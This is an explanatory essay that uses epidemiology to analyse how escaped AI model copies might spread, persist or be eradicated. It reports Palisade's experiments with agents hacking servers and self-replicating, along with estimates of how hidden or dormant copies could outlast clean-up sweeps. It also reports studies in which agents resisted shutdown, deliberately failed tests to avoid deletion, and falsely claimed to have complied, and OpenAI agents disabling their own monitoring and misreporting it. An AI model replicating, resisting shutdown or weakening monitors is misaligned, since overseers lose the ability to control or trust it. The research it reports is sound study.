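A disease becomes endemic when it keeps circulating in a population without new introductions from outside. Over the long run, each case leads to about one other. Births add people who have never had the disease, and people who have had it can become susceptible again as their immunity fades or the pathogen changes. COVID-19 is now endemic in the United States. Silk, Prill and colleagues (2026), in *Respiratory Virus Activity*, estimate that it was associated with between 34,000 and 53,000 deaths there from October 2024 to early July 2025.

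The 1918 influenza followed the same course, but did far more harm first. According to *1918 Influenza* (Taubenberger and Morens, 2006), about a third of the world's people fell ill and about 50 million died. The disease came in three waves within about a year, with barely noticeable gaps between them in some places. Taubenberger and Morens could not explain how one wave could run out of people to infect and another spread rapidly a few weeks later. Within a few years, influenza had settled into yearly epidemics with much lower death rates. Descendants of the 1918 virus caused almost every later case of influenza A up to 2006. Taubenberger and Morens expect that human influenza would disappear if the virus stopped changing, because immunity would eventually catch up.

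### Do pathogens become milder?

Many people believe that every pathogen becomes milder over time, because one that kills its hosts cannot spread. The best-known evidence comes from the myxoma virus, which Australian authorities released in 1950 to control wild European rabbits. It killed about 99.8 per cent of the rabbits it infected. Over the following decades, the virologist Frank Fenner and his colleagues collected wild samples of the virus and tested them on laboratory rabbits.

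The virus did become slightly milder at first. According to *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents*, weaker strains had become the most common within two years. They still killed 90 to 99 per cent of infected rabbits, but more slowly, which gave mosquitoes more time to pick up the virus from the rabbits' skin. Very mild strains spread less well because the rabbits' immune systems could control them. *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* explains that moderately weakened strains therefore became dominant, and that much the same happened in Europe after the release of a different strain in France.

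The rabbits that survived passed on their resistance, and weakened viruses spread less well in resistant rabbits. *Genomic and phenotypic characterization of myxoma virus from Great Britain* says this probably favoured more virulent strains. *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* reports that viruses from the 1990s caused a new and highly lethal collapse of the immune system in laboratory rabbits. Some of these viruses killed faster than the original strain.

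Myxomatosis therefore does not support the general belief that diseases become milder over time. Natural selection favours strains that spread well, and these are milder only when killing the host quickly limits their spread. This limit is much weaker for COVID-19, because patients pass on much of the infection before they are seriously ill.

### Could escaped AI copies burn out?

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 petered out before OpenAI tried to stop it, partly because many of the agents' runs had ended. But this was a breakout, and those runs depended on computers that OpenAI controlled. No one has seen a population of escaped copies grow or die out, so any claim about whether one would burn out rests on argument alone. The numbers in this section are invented to illustrate those arguments.

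The best reason to expect burnout is that running a large model costs money. Suppose a copy needs eight data-centre processors that each rent for $2 an hour. It would have to pay about $140,000 a year, and a rental company will cut off any customer who stops paying, whether or not that customer is an AI. The copy could hijack processors instead, but their owners have a reason to investigate unexplained use or a higher bill. An early copy might also lose its only server before it had set up a second, just as many single cases of a disease that spreads unevenly don't start an outbreak.

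An escaped AI also has fewer possible hosts than a virus, because there are far fewer computers that can run a large model at a useful speed than there are people to infect. If the copies sell work to pay for their servers, they compete with each other. A thousand copies offering the same service would drive down its price, and those that earned too little would lose their servers.

A shortage of hosts ends an epidemic only if the hosts stay immune. A server that has been wiped can run another copy right away unless its owner has also closed the way in. In the standard model, an infection that leaves no immunity does not burn out. It settles at a level where a share 1 − 1/R0 of hosts is infected at any time, or two thirds for an R0 of 3. Competition for income has a similar effect. When some copies lose their servers, the rest can get more work, so the number of copies levels off instead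 of falling to zero.

Obsolescence could bring the number down further. An escaped copy's weights don't change unless someone trains them further, while defenders and customers get better models every few months. The copy would therefore find it harder to break into machines and to earn money honestly. Suppose R starts at 3 and halves every year as a result. It falls below 1 after about 19 months, and the running copies then die out.

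If each generation of copies took a week, more than 80 generations would pass in the nineteen months before R fell below 1, and the copies would have filled all the hardware they could get long before then. They would burn out eventually, but only after they had done harm. A capable copy could also use some of its compute to train itself further, or download a newer open model and hand its work over to that.

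Old software can also survive for years even as defences improve. The Conficker worm was still on nearly a million machines six years after it appeared, long after its makers had abandoned it. The comparison with an escaped AI is imperfect, because a small worm barely affects the owner of a home computer and a large model would be much harder to overlook.

Falling hardware prices also make burnout less likely. If the cost of running the same model halved every two years, the $140,000 would fall to $17,500 in six. A copy that couldn't earn enough to cover its costs at first might do so later, or it might run on equipment that many small businesses and some hobbyists already own. R could rise or fall over the years, depending on whether the model's running costs fell faster than its usefulness, and nobody knows which would happen.

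People who find the model useful, or who think it deserves to exist, may also pay to keep a copy running. That copy would not need to earn money or run on hijacked machines.

Escaped copies might become less troublesome, as myxoma virus first became less deadly. Many people would have reason to hunt down a copy that steals money or breaks into hospitals, but very little reason to hunt down one that pays its bills and does ordinary work. After a few years, most of the surviving copies might be quiet ones. Since all the copies would start with the same weights, the differences between them would have to come from their instructions, stored notes or later training. A copy that survives by avoiding attention could still be harmful, just as a less deadly strain of myxoma still killed 90 per cent of rabbits.

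It is therefore reasonable to expect burnout among copies that have to pay or steal to keep running, though it may take years. Stored weights will not burn out this way because they need neither power nor income, whereas a laboratory has to keep a virus frozen. Drives wear out, but anyone can move the file to a new one without losing any data. Few people have a reason to run the LLaMA files that leaked in 2023, now that much better models are free, but the files are still on an unknown number of drives and would work as well today as they did then.

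## Deleting every copy

If Meta had deleted LLaMA from its own servers the day after the 2023 leak, every downloaded copy would still have worked, because a copied file doesn't depend on the original. To end a weight escape, responders have to remove each copy separately or take away something the copies need to run.

### What a copy needs

A running copy needs the model's weights, processors with enough fast memory to hold them, and software to load the model and carry out its commands. Anyone can download such software for free, so the constraints are the weights and the memory.

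Larger models are harder to copy and run elsewhere because they take longer to transfer and need more processors. Qwen3.5-122B, whose weights the Chinese company Alibaba publishes, takes up about 119 gigabytes and runs on two data-centre processors. Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that some leading models may have more than 5 trillion weights. At one byte each, 5 trillion weights would take up 5,000 gigabytes, and running the model would take about 80 processors. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, Qwen3.5-122B takes 16 minutes to copy, and the larger model would take about 11 hours.

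A model also needs some skill to spread without human help. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests four abilities: obtaining the weights, obtaining money or compute, setting up the new copy, and keeping it running. Most early experiments tested such abilities separately or gave the model access to the new machine from the start.

### Palisade's experiment

In May 2026 Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, published the first test that combined breaking into a computer with copying a model onto it. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., 2026) describes more than 1,000 runs. A typical run used two closed-off environments on one server. The first held the agent and the files to copy, and the second ran a website in which the researchers had planted a security flaw. The researchers gave the agent a single prompt to break in and set up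 a working copy of the model and its software in the second environment, and they gave it no help after that. A run succeeded if the new copy answered a test query.

The Qwen agents copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT agents installed Qwen3.5-122B instead because they could not copy theirs, which Anthropic and OpenAI keep on their own servers. The table gives the results for the first target.

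| Agent | Weights it copied | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 19% (9 of 47) | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 33% (16 of 48) | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% (2 of 36) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% (29 of 36) | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% (0 of 47) | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% (12 of 36) | 15% |

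The 81 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 therefore measures how well the model installs another company's model on a badly protected machine, and is not evidence that Claude could get its own weights out of Anthropic. If a Claude agent did the same outside a laboratory, Anthropic could stop it by refusing to run Claude, but the Qwen copies the agent had already installed would keep running.

Air and colleagues leave refusals out of their headline rates because they wanted to measure ability. The last column may be more relevant to someone worried about an accident. It provides little reassurance about criminals, who can train the refusals out of any model whose weights they have.

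Breaking in was easier than making a working copy. Claude Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but produced only two working copies. Most of the improvement over the following year came in moving the files and starting the model. The high break-in rate also shows how weak the targets were.

The copies could repeat the process. Qwen3.5-122B did so in 9 per cent of attempts on a second target and 6 per cent on a third, again excluding refusals. In a separate demonstration, the researchers started Qwen3.6-27B once on a rented machine in Canada. It copied itself to the United States, the new copy spread to Finland, and the Finnish copy spread to India. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers stopped the experiment while the last copy was still working.

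Each of those copies was complete. In *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*, Min (2026) concludes that shutting down one infected computer is not enough once working copies exist elsewhere. Responders would have needed help from hosting companies in four countries within an afternoon.

In some runs the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the machine it was on. Nobody had suggested this, and the agent worked out for itself that the weights were public. Cleaning every hacked machine would leave that public copy available.

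### How much the experiment proves

Air and colleagues list the limits of their test. Each website had one easy-to-exploit flaw and none of the usual defences, such as a firewall or software that detects intruders. Each also stored login details for the underlying machine, which real websites rarely do. The prompt named the target. Outside the laboratory, an agent would have to find vulnerable servers with suitable processors, and the researchers think this is probably the main obstacle.

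They also told the agents to replicate, so the results don't show whether a model would try on its own. According to Air and colleagues, AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its tests by the end of 2025, although the measured ability had risen from 5 to 60 per cent in two years. Developers have given self-replication less weight in their safety rules. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic dropped it from the thresholds that trigger a higher level of safeguards, and OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer delays a release.

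Outside experts mostly respected the work but were not alarmed by the danger. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and expected much less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption, called the system "a worm with a planner attached". That is a fair description, but even a worm without a planner can persist for years. Conficker was still on nearly a million machines after six years.

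Jeff Watkins, an AI consultant, told Live Science that a model as powerful as Claude Mythos could not feasibly copy itself at present because it needs too many resources. The article adds that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network would attract attention. These objections are convincing for the largest models but much less so for Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on one processor. Air and colleagues point out that large transfers are routine at organisations that work with AI. Those organisations also have the processors, so a transfer would look least suspicious in the places best equipped to run a copy. For now, Watkins worries more about criminals using agents to speed up ordinary break-ins.

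Palisade also built a public simulator, which uses the measured success rates and times and assumes that the copies never run out of targets. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that Claude Opus produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours in this simulation, which the researchers call an upper limit. At that pace, the number of copies doubles every 53 minutes and would reach 169 million after another 12 hours, probably more than the world's processors could run. Real copies would run short of vulnerable machines long before that.

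Low success rates are only partly reassuring, however, because a copy can keep trying. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), which tested a similar program in a closed network, found that individual attacks often failed but that copies could keep attacking difficult targets until an attack succeeded. If each attempt takes an hour and 6 per cent succeed, a copy sets up about 1.4 new ones a day. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. A copy that survived that long would set up about 14 others, so R would be about 14. If the owners wiped it within 12 hours, R would be about 0.7. These figures are illustrative and assume an endless supply of targets as weak as Palisade's.

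### Smaller models on cheaper machines

Smaller models could run on many more machines. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, describe tests at Anthropic aimed at household devices. According to Nolan, they split a 26-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android television boxes that cost about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the model, but the boxes could run it slowly together.

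In another test, Zhou and Freeman placed an AI worm on one of eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger open model, reached all eight in four of five trials. The small models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. They were better at setting up a model when earlier copies had left them notes, and their success rate rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones. Based on the past rate of improvement, Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 on this task by the end of 2026.

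Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experimenters' own software had started the AI programs, that the prompt told them to spread, and that the target machines required no password. Even with these advantages, he wrote, the experiment "failed to demonstrate the headline". He is right that nobody has shown a small model spreading across household devices from start to finish, so the claim is a forecast, though its deadline is unusually close.

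A model spread over 15 boxes is also fragile. If an owner unplugs one, the copy stops until it finds a replacement for the missing piece. A million infected boxes would make only about 67,000 copies, and Zhou and Freeman expect such a population to double over days, not minutes. But few people check what their television box is doing, and Zhou and Freeman stress that there would be no central point to shut off. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes their advice to harden devices but also "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay".

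### Removing 99 per cent

How much a large but incomplete clean-up achieves depends mostly on how fast the survivors multiply. Suppose the number of copies grows at a rate r, so that N copies become N × exp(rt) after a time t. Responders then remove a fraction f of them in one sweep, leaving N(1 − f). The population is back at its old size when (1 − f) × exp(rt) = 1, which happens after

t = ln(1/(1 − f)) / r

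If the copies double every day, the growth rate r is ln 2, or about 0.69 per day. Removing 99 per cent of them then sets their growth back by 4.61/0.69, or 6.6 days. The same formula applies to a pathogen. The growth rates below are illustrative.

| Population doubles every | 90% removed | 99% removed | 99.9% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 minutes (near the simulator's pace) | 2.8 hours | 5.5 hours | 8.3 hours |
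| 1 day | 3.3 days | 6.6 days | 10 days |
| 2.5 days (an outbreak with an R of 3 and four days per generation) | 8 days | 17 days | 25 days |
| 3 days (a slow spread across household devices) | 10 days | 20 days | 30 days |

Each tenfold reduction in the number of surviving copies delays their regrowth by the same 3.3 doubling times, although the last copies are usually the hardest to find. The delay helps if responders use it to patch machines and cancel stolen passwords, which lowers the survivors' growth rate, r.

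Defenders can also repeat the sweep. If the copies double every day and a daily sweep removes 90 per cent of them, their number falls to a fifth each day. Ten thousand copies become 2,000, then 400, 80, 16 and about 3, and by the sixth day the average number left is below one. Any daily sweep that removes more than half of the copies would eventually delete them all.

This calculation assumes that every sweep works as well as the last, but later sweeps would probably work less well because the surviving copies are the ones the search method missed. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 copies are on machines in a country that does not cooperate. Repeating the sweep elsewhere every day does not affect them, and they grow back to 10,000 in 6.6 days.

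### The last few copies

When only a handful of copies remain, chance begins to matter, as it does for the first case of an outbreak. Suppose each copy sets up new ones at a rate b and disappears at a rate d, whether through searches or bad luck. The next thing to happen to a lone copy is either removal, with probability d/(b + d), or the creation of a second copy, with probability b/(b + d). If q is the chance that a lone copy's whole line eventually dies out, then

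q = d/(b + d) + [b/(b + d)] × q²

The square is there because, once there are two copies, both lines have to die out. The equation has two solutions, 1 and d/b. If d is at least as large as b, extinction is certain, though it may take a while. If d is smaller, q is d/b, and the chance that n independent survivors all die out is

(d/b)^n

Since a copy lasts 1/d on average, R is b/d, and a lone copy's line dies out with probability 1/R. At an R of 3, that is one chance in three. For Roberts and colleagues' two diseases, also with an R0 of 3, the chance that an outbreak starting from a single case would die out was 6 per cent for one and 76 per cent for the other. The simple formula is therefore only a rough guide when some cases or copies produce far more new ones than others.

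If each copy sets up one new copy a day and lasts two days on average, d is half of b, and a single survivor's line dies out half the time. The chance that every line dies out is one in eight with three survivors and one in 1,024 with ten. Thoroughness therefore matters much more for eliminating the copies than for delaying their regrowth. The population grows at b − d, or 0.5 per day, so improving a sweep of 1,000 copies from 99 to 99.9 per cent delays regrowth by only 4.6 more days. But it also cuts the survivors from ten to one, which raises the chance of eliminating every copy from 0.1 to 50 per cent. If responders can instead raise d to nine tenths of b, even ten survivors die out about 35 per cent of the time.

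The formula also assumes that the survivors' fates are independent, which is doubtful for copies of one model because they have the same weights and may make the same mistakes. If ten survivors each had an independent, even chance of dying out, all ten would die out one time in 1,024. But if there is an even chance that some shared habit gives all of them away, and otherwise nobody can find any of them, all ten die out half the time. People infected with the same virus differ more, in how many others they meet and how soon they see a doctor.

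### Dormant copies

A sweep won't remove a dormant copy, and neither will good luck. The copy sends no messages that could reveal it, and on an encrypted drive its file looks like any other encrypted data. The extinction formula doesn't count dormant copies, so it can give a 100 per cent probability of extinction for a population that returns the following year.

Small chances of a restart add up across drives and years. Suppose 20 forgotten drives hold the weights, and each year there is a 2 per cent chance per drive that a person or program starts the model from it. The chance of at least one restart is 33 per cent in the first year (1 − 0.98^20) and 98 per cent over ten years. If responders found and erased half of the drives at the start, the ten-year figure would fall only to 87 per cent.

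Responders would not know how many copies they had to find. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, considers a model that has reached only a small group of people. The authorities might still be able to stop it from spreading further, but checking that nobody had made another copy would be extremely difficult. If thousands of people have downloaded the model and it can run on hardware that no one monitors, preventing its use could be effectively impossible, according to the paper.

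Running copies can also hide. Gruetzemacher imagines that the authorities have disconnected networks to contain a dangerous AI and then restored the power. The AI could persist on the disconnected machines and would probably not reveal itself. Seeing no sign of it, officials would be tempted to reconnect the networks. Gruetzemacher thinks that replacing the network and computing hardware would give nearly complete confidence that the AI was gone. Such a replacement is feasible for one building but enormously expensive for a country.

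Smallpox does not lie dormant in people, which made the last cases easier to find. A patient recovers or dies within weeks, so a case that searchers missed either infected someone else, who also developed the rash, or was the last in its chain of infection. WHO accepted that a country was free of smallpox only after at least two years of active searching without a case. At about two weeks per generation, a hidden chain would have had to go unnoticed for some 50 generations in a row. The last person to catch smallpox naturally, a hospital cook in Somalia called Ali Maow Maalin, fell ill in October 1977. Searchers followed up reports of rashes in the region for the next two years and found no more smallpox.

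Two years with no sign of activity would mean far less after an AI escape than after an epidemic. They would be good evidence that no copies were still spreading in ways people could detect, but almost no evidence about whether copies remained on people's drives.

Laboratories kept dormant copies of the smallpox virus in freezers, and one of these caused the last death from the disease. In 1978 Janet Parker, a photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school, died after catching a strain that a laboratory in the building was studying. Her mother also caught smallpox but survived. Laboratories then destroyed their stocks or handed them over until only two officially held the virus, one at CDC in Atlanta and one in Russia. WHO's member states have put off destroying these last stocks several times, partly because researchers want live virus for work on drugs and vaccines.

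The official list was also incomplete. In 2014, 34 years after WHO declared smallpox eradicated, workers clearing a storage room on the NIH campus near Washington found six forgotten vials of the virus from the 1950s. Tests showed that two still contained live virus. The vials had been overlooked in a government building, in a field where only specialists handle the material and inspectors know what to look for. Copies of model weights would be harder to find, because they can be on anyone's drive under any name, and making another takes a few minutes and no skill.

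Time affects a stored virus and a stored model differently. Countries stopped routine smallpox vaccination around 1980, so most people alive today have no immunity, and a release would be more dangerous now than in 1978. Governments keep smallpox vaccine in store for this reason, but they were still able to end the eradication campaign. An old model would return to computers with years of newer patches, although cheaper hardware would let it run in more places. It might be similarly reasonable to stop searching for a dormant copy of an obsolete model while keeping some defences ready. Stopping the search would be much harder to defend if the model were still among the most capable.

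### Could escaped copies survive at all?

Searching for the last copy matters only if escaped copies can survive their first months, and people who study AI risk disagree about whether they can.

Sceptics expect escaped copies to be constantly pursued and confined to the fringes of society. A copy that steals to pay for its servers gives the police a reason to look for it, and security agencies have decades of experience with networks of hijacked computers. A copy that earns money honestly still needs a hosting company and a payment provider, and either can drop it because of bad publicity alone. Growth does not solve the problem, because a thousand working agents leave more traces than ten. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gave the sceptics some support, finding that models could not reliably pass the identity checks for renting cloud computers. But agents have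 become considerably more capable since then, and a human accomplice could pass the checks for them.

Others think that rented and stolen compute is too hard to police. Suitable processors are scattered around the world, many in gaming computers, and nobody keeps a register of them. Some companies have rented out servers with eight data-centre processors without asking who the customer was. A hosting company may have no clear legal right to cut off a customer who pays on time and breaks no law. Copies could also split into groups with different hosts and sources of income, so that discovering one group would not expose the rest. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director and one of Air's co-authors, told The Guardian that the world was fast approaching a point where "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI".

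Ladish's warning goes well beyond his own group's evidence, which covers weak targets and small models. Still, the two camps disagree less than it seems. Many who expect escaped copies to survive accept that governments could keep them away from most of the world's processors, and that the copies would struggle to compete with companies that have far more processors. They claim that removing the last copies would be very hard. The sceptics mainly argue about how large and influential the population of copies could become. Constant pursuit can keep a population small for years without eliminating it, as it does with criminal hackers.

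To end an escape, copies must be removed faster than new ones are made everywhere they can run. If hosts in most countries shut a copy down within a day but those in one country take a year, the copies in that country can sustain the whole population and send new ones abroad after every clean-up.

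## Resistance to the remedy

The calculations for deleting copies assumed that only the responders would change their methods, but their target may change too. Viruses that a drug cannot stop survive it, and a criminal who loses one server can rent another. An AI system might prepare for a remedy before anyone has tried it.

### Drug resistance and vaccine escape

Pathogens become resistant without foresight. A virus makes random errors when it copies itself, and occasionally an error alters the site where a drug binds. The altered virus has no advantage in an untreated patient and often grows more slowly than the rest, but when the patient is treated, the drug suppresses the unaltered virus, so the altered one can take over and spread to other people.

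The influenza drug oseltamivir, sold as Tamiflu, blocks a protein that new viruses need to leave an infected cell. A single mutation in that protein, H275Y, makes the virus several hundred times less sensitive to the drug. *Influenza viruses*, a review of treatment and resistance, describes two trials in which about one in six infections became resistant during treatment, perhaps because the doses were too low. Resistant viruses spread poorly at the time, so researchers did not expect them to matter much.

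They turned out to be wrong in the winter of 2007–08, when an H1N1 strain with the mutation spread well. According to *Antivirals Targeting the Surface Glycoproteins of Influenza Virus*, this was largely because other mutations offset the harm it did to the virus, and the strain became dominant worldwide within months. *A two-year survey of the oseltamivir-resistant influenza A(H1N1) virus in Yamagata, Japan* reports that at most 2.6 per cent of Japan's H1N1 samples were resistant that season. The next season, 99.6 per cent carried the mutation.

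A small advantage is enough to cause such a change. If each resistant infection leads to s times as many new infections as a sensitive one, the ratio of resistant to sensitive cases grows by a factor of s in every generation. Going from 2.6 to 99.6 per cent multiplies that ratio by about 9,300. A year has about 120 three-day generations, so an advantage of 8 per cent (s = 1.08) would be enough. This figure is rough because influenza spreads unevenly over the year and some resistant viruses may have come from abroad.

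Use of the drug may have contributed only a little to the spread of resistance. *Oseltamivir-Resistant Influenza Virus A (H1N1), Europe, 2007–08 Season* found that the resistant virus spread in Europe even though few people there took antiviral drugs. It belonged to a new variant that was spreading anyway. The resistance mutation did not protect the virus against zanamivir, a similar drug, so doctors had an alternative. The strain, a descendant of the virus that had returned in 1977, disappeared after the 2009 pandemic.

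Vaccine escape works in the same way. When most people are immune to one version of a virus, a version with altered surface proteins can infect more people. In England in the winter of 2021–22, six months after the second dose, the Pfizer vaccine prevented more than 60 per cent of symptomatic infections with the Delta variant of COVID-19 but only about 9 per cent of those with Omicron. Fading immunity cannot explain the gap, because the same time had passed since vaccination in both cases. Many people had also had the disease by then, so it is unclear how much of Omicron's advantage came from escaping immunity from vaccines and how much from escaping immunity from earlier infections.

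### Emotet

Human adversaries, unlike viruses, can plan their return. Emotet was a botnet, a network of infected computers controlled through an attacker's servers. It spread through huge spam campaigns, and its operators let other criminals, including ransomware gangs, use the infected machines.

In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took control of the Emotet malware's servers, according to Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). On 25 April they made the program uninstall itself from every infected computer. OCCRP's *Europol* (2021) reports that Ukrainian police had identified two people involved in Emotet and raided a home.

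Emotet returned in November. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) describes how another botnet, TrickBot, began installing a new version of Emotet on machines that TrickBot already controlled. The gangs behind the two botnets had worked together before, and Cryptolaemus, a group of researchers who had helped the police, had known that Emotet might return this way. Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues at the security firm Check Point note that TrickBot had survived a serious attempt to disrupt it in October 2020.

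TrickBot played the same role for Emotet as an animal reservoir does for a disease, except that people had arranged it. The police had removed the infections, but enough of the gang was still free to write a new version and ask for help. Still, the operation gave potential victims almost ten months of relief, and the new botnet was small at first and sent no spam.

### Copying and planning together

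Unlike a virus, which copies itself but cannot plan, an escaped AI system could do both, and every running copy would be able to plan. Emotet's operators could also plan, but there were only a few of them, and the police could arrest them. Deleting 99 per cent of an AI system's copies would leave the rest still able to plan, much as cleaning 99 per cent of the machines Emotet infected would leave all its operators free.

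An escaped AI could prepare for a clean-up by spreading out, leaving dormant copies or persuading someone to shelter it. Nobody has seen an escaped AI do any of this. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents built a new message board soon after a clean-up wiped the old one. OpenAI describes this as communication through unauthorised channels, but the agents were probably just continuing with their tests. METR nevertheless expected hidden deployments to become substantially harder to remove.

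The usual reason to expect resistance is that a system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it keeps running. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a version of this in 2024. Under six assumptions about an agent's preferences, the agent will try to stop people from pressing its shutdown button if it prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses it.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that much depends on what else the agent wants, since an agent that also cares about people's wishes may have good reason to stop when they ask. His example is his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it has found on a walk but drops it when told to. Experiments are needed to find out whether AI systems behave more like the dog or the agent in the theorem.

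### The shutdown experiments

In 2025 Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave thirteen models a list of simple mathematics problems. Partway through, they warned each model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it got around the shutdown and answered further questions. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

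Critics, including Google DeepMind's interpretability team, thought ambiguous instructions explained this. The models had to finish the problems and accept a shutdown that would stop them from finishing, and nobody had told them which mattered more. When Schlatter and colleagues told models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to zero for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over everything else reduced its resistance to 2 per cent. The DeepMind team ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini with instructions that also explained how to comply. None of the three resisted, even when the team told them that a newer model would replace them.

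Thorstad adds that the task was harmless, that it was a single study, and that most of the remaining resistance came from one model, Grok 4. The last point is a little too strong. In December 2025, a participant in a BlueDot AI safety course repeated the experiment with 100 runs of o4-mini. The model resisted in about 15 per cent of runs, even though the system instructions told it to allow the shutdown. The original study had found 23 per cent for the same model.

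With instructions modelled on DeepMind's, o4-mini did not resist in any of 100 runs. That result is compatible with a true rate of resistance of up to about 3 per cent.

Newer tests cover much more varied work. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted requests to stop into recorded sessions of programming and other computer work. They ran 63,000 tests on seven models, using six kinds of request at ten points in each session. The models could check a digital signature to see whether a request came from their operator. They failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6 per cent of tests, depending on the set of tasks.

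Earlier runs without the signature check gave quite different results. Biyani and colleagues had also hidden fake stop requests in files that the agents read, and the agents were supposed to keep working. The table gives the results for one set of tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Ignored a real request, signature check available | Ignored a real request, no check | Stopped for a fake request, no check |
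|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Some apparent resistance is therefore reasonable caution, because an attacker could easily sabotage an agent that stops whenever a line of text tells it to. But caution does not explain why some agents confirmed the signature and kept working. Many gave no reason, while others put the task first or said they had nearly finished. When told to stop because its budget was running out, Kimi wrote that it had to "quickly apply the fix" first.

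These tests measure whether an agent stops when someone asks it to. In a breakout, the developer can end the run whatever the agent does. After a weight escape, the developer could in principle publish a signed order to stop and hope that the copies obeyed. If 1 per cent of the copies ignored it, they would keep running, and a thief could remove the signature check from every copy.

### For the task or for itself

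An agent may block its own shutdown to finish a job or to stay in existence, and the two cases may look the same from outside. Responders need to know which one they are dealing with, because cancelling the job might be enough to stop the agent in the first case but not in the second.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two motives in *SurvAIval*. In their 142 scenarios, a simulated person hands an agent a decision about the agent's own future, such as whether to shut down or hand over to a replacement. They count any attempt to prevent, delay or reverse the outcome the person needs, whatever the reason. Across 15 models, agents made such attempts in 26 per cent of runs, and in 70 per cent of those runs the outcome never happened. The rate of attempts was highest, at 69 per cent, when the decision was about giving up access or compute, which responders to an escape would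 want an agent to do.

The agents cited their own fate in 37 per cent of these cases, the task in 30 per cent and other people in 19 per cent. A stated reason may not be the real one, so Zhang and colleagues also changed the circumstances. When the agent faced restriction instead of permanent deletion, cases citing its own fate fell from 10 to 3 per cent of all runs, while cases citing the task stayed at 12 per cent. When the work was less likely to fail without the agent, cases citing the task roughly halved, while those citing the other reasons did not change.

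Pairs of nearly identical scenarios gave clearer evidence. Agents deliberately failed a knowledge test in 24 per cent of runs when a high score would get them replaced and deleted, and in 5 per cent when the score had no such consequence. In another pair, agents had to uninstall themselves and delete their memory. They resisted in 10 per cent of runs in the ordinary version, and in 54 per cent when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes.

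Both motives therefore seem to affect behaviour, at least in tests built to provoke it. Neither result shows that a model wants to survive in the way a person does. The rates depend heavily on the setting. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate in *SurvAIval*, 64 per cent, but ignored at most 1.1 per cent of requests in *ShutdownMod* when it could check the signature. It usually obeyed a direct order but often protected itself when someone left the decision to it. Two of the three models whose reasoning Zhang and colleagues saved called almost every run a test, although telling agents outright that they were being tested changed their behaviour only slightly.

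An agent's reports about itself may be the most worrying result for anyone trying to contain it. In 35 per cent of self-preservation cases, the agent promised to take the required step and never did. In another 9 per cent, it falsely claimed to have taken it. A responder who relied only on the conversation would have believed the remedy had worked.

### The monitors that agents weakened

OpenAI's agents have also interfered with a safeguard during ordinary work. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases from October 2026, which the company disclosed on 20 October. In the first, an agent doing a repair turned off automatic alerts to the security team because it applied an earlier instruction not to send messages while it searched a chat history. In the second, an agent moving a program to a new system removed the program's link to the monitoring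 so that the result would match a reference version, then told the user that it had not removed the monitor.

Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguard, then read routine instructions as permission to weaken it. OpenAI said the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents were too determined to complete their tasks, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that the company did not rate the incidents among its most severe.

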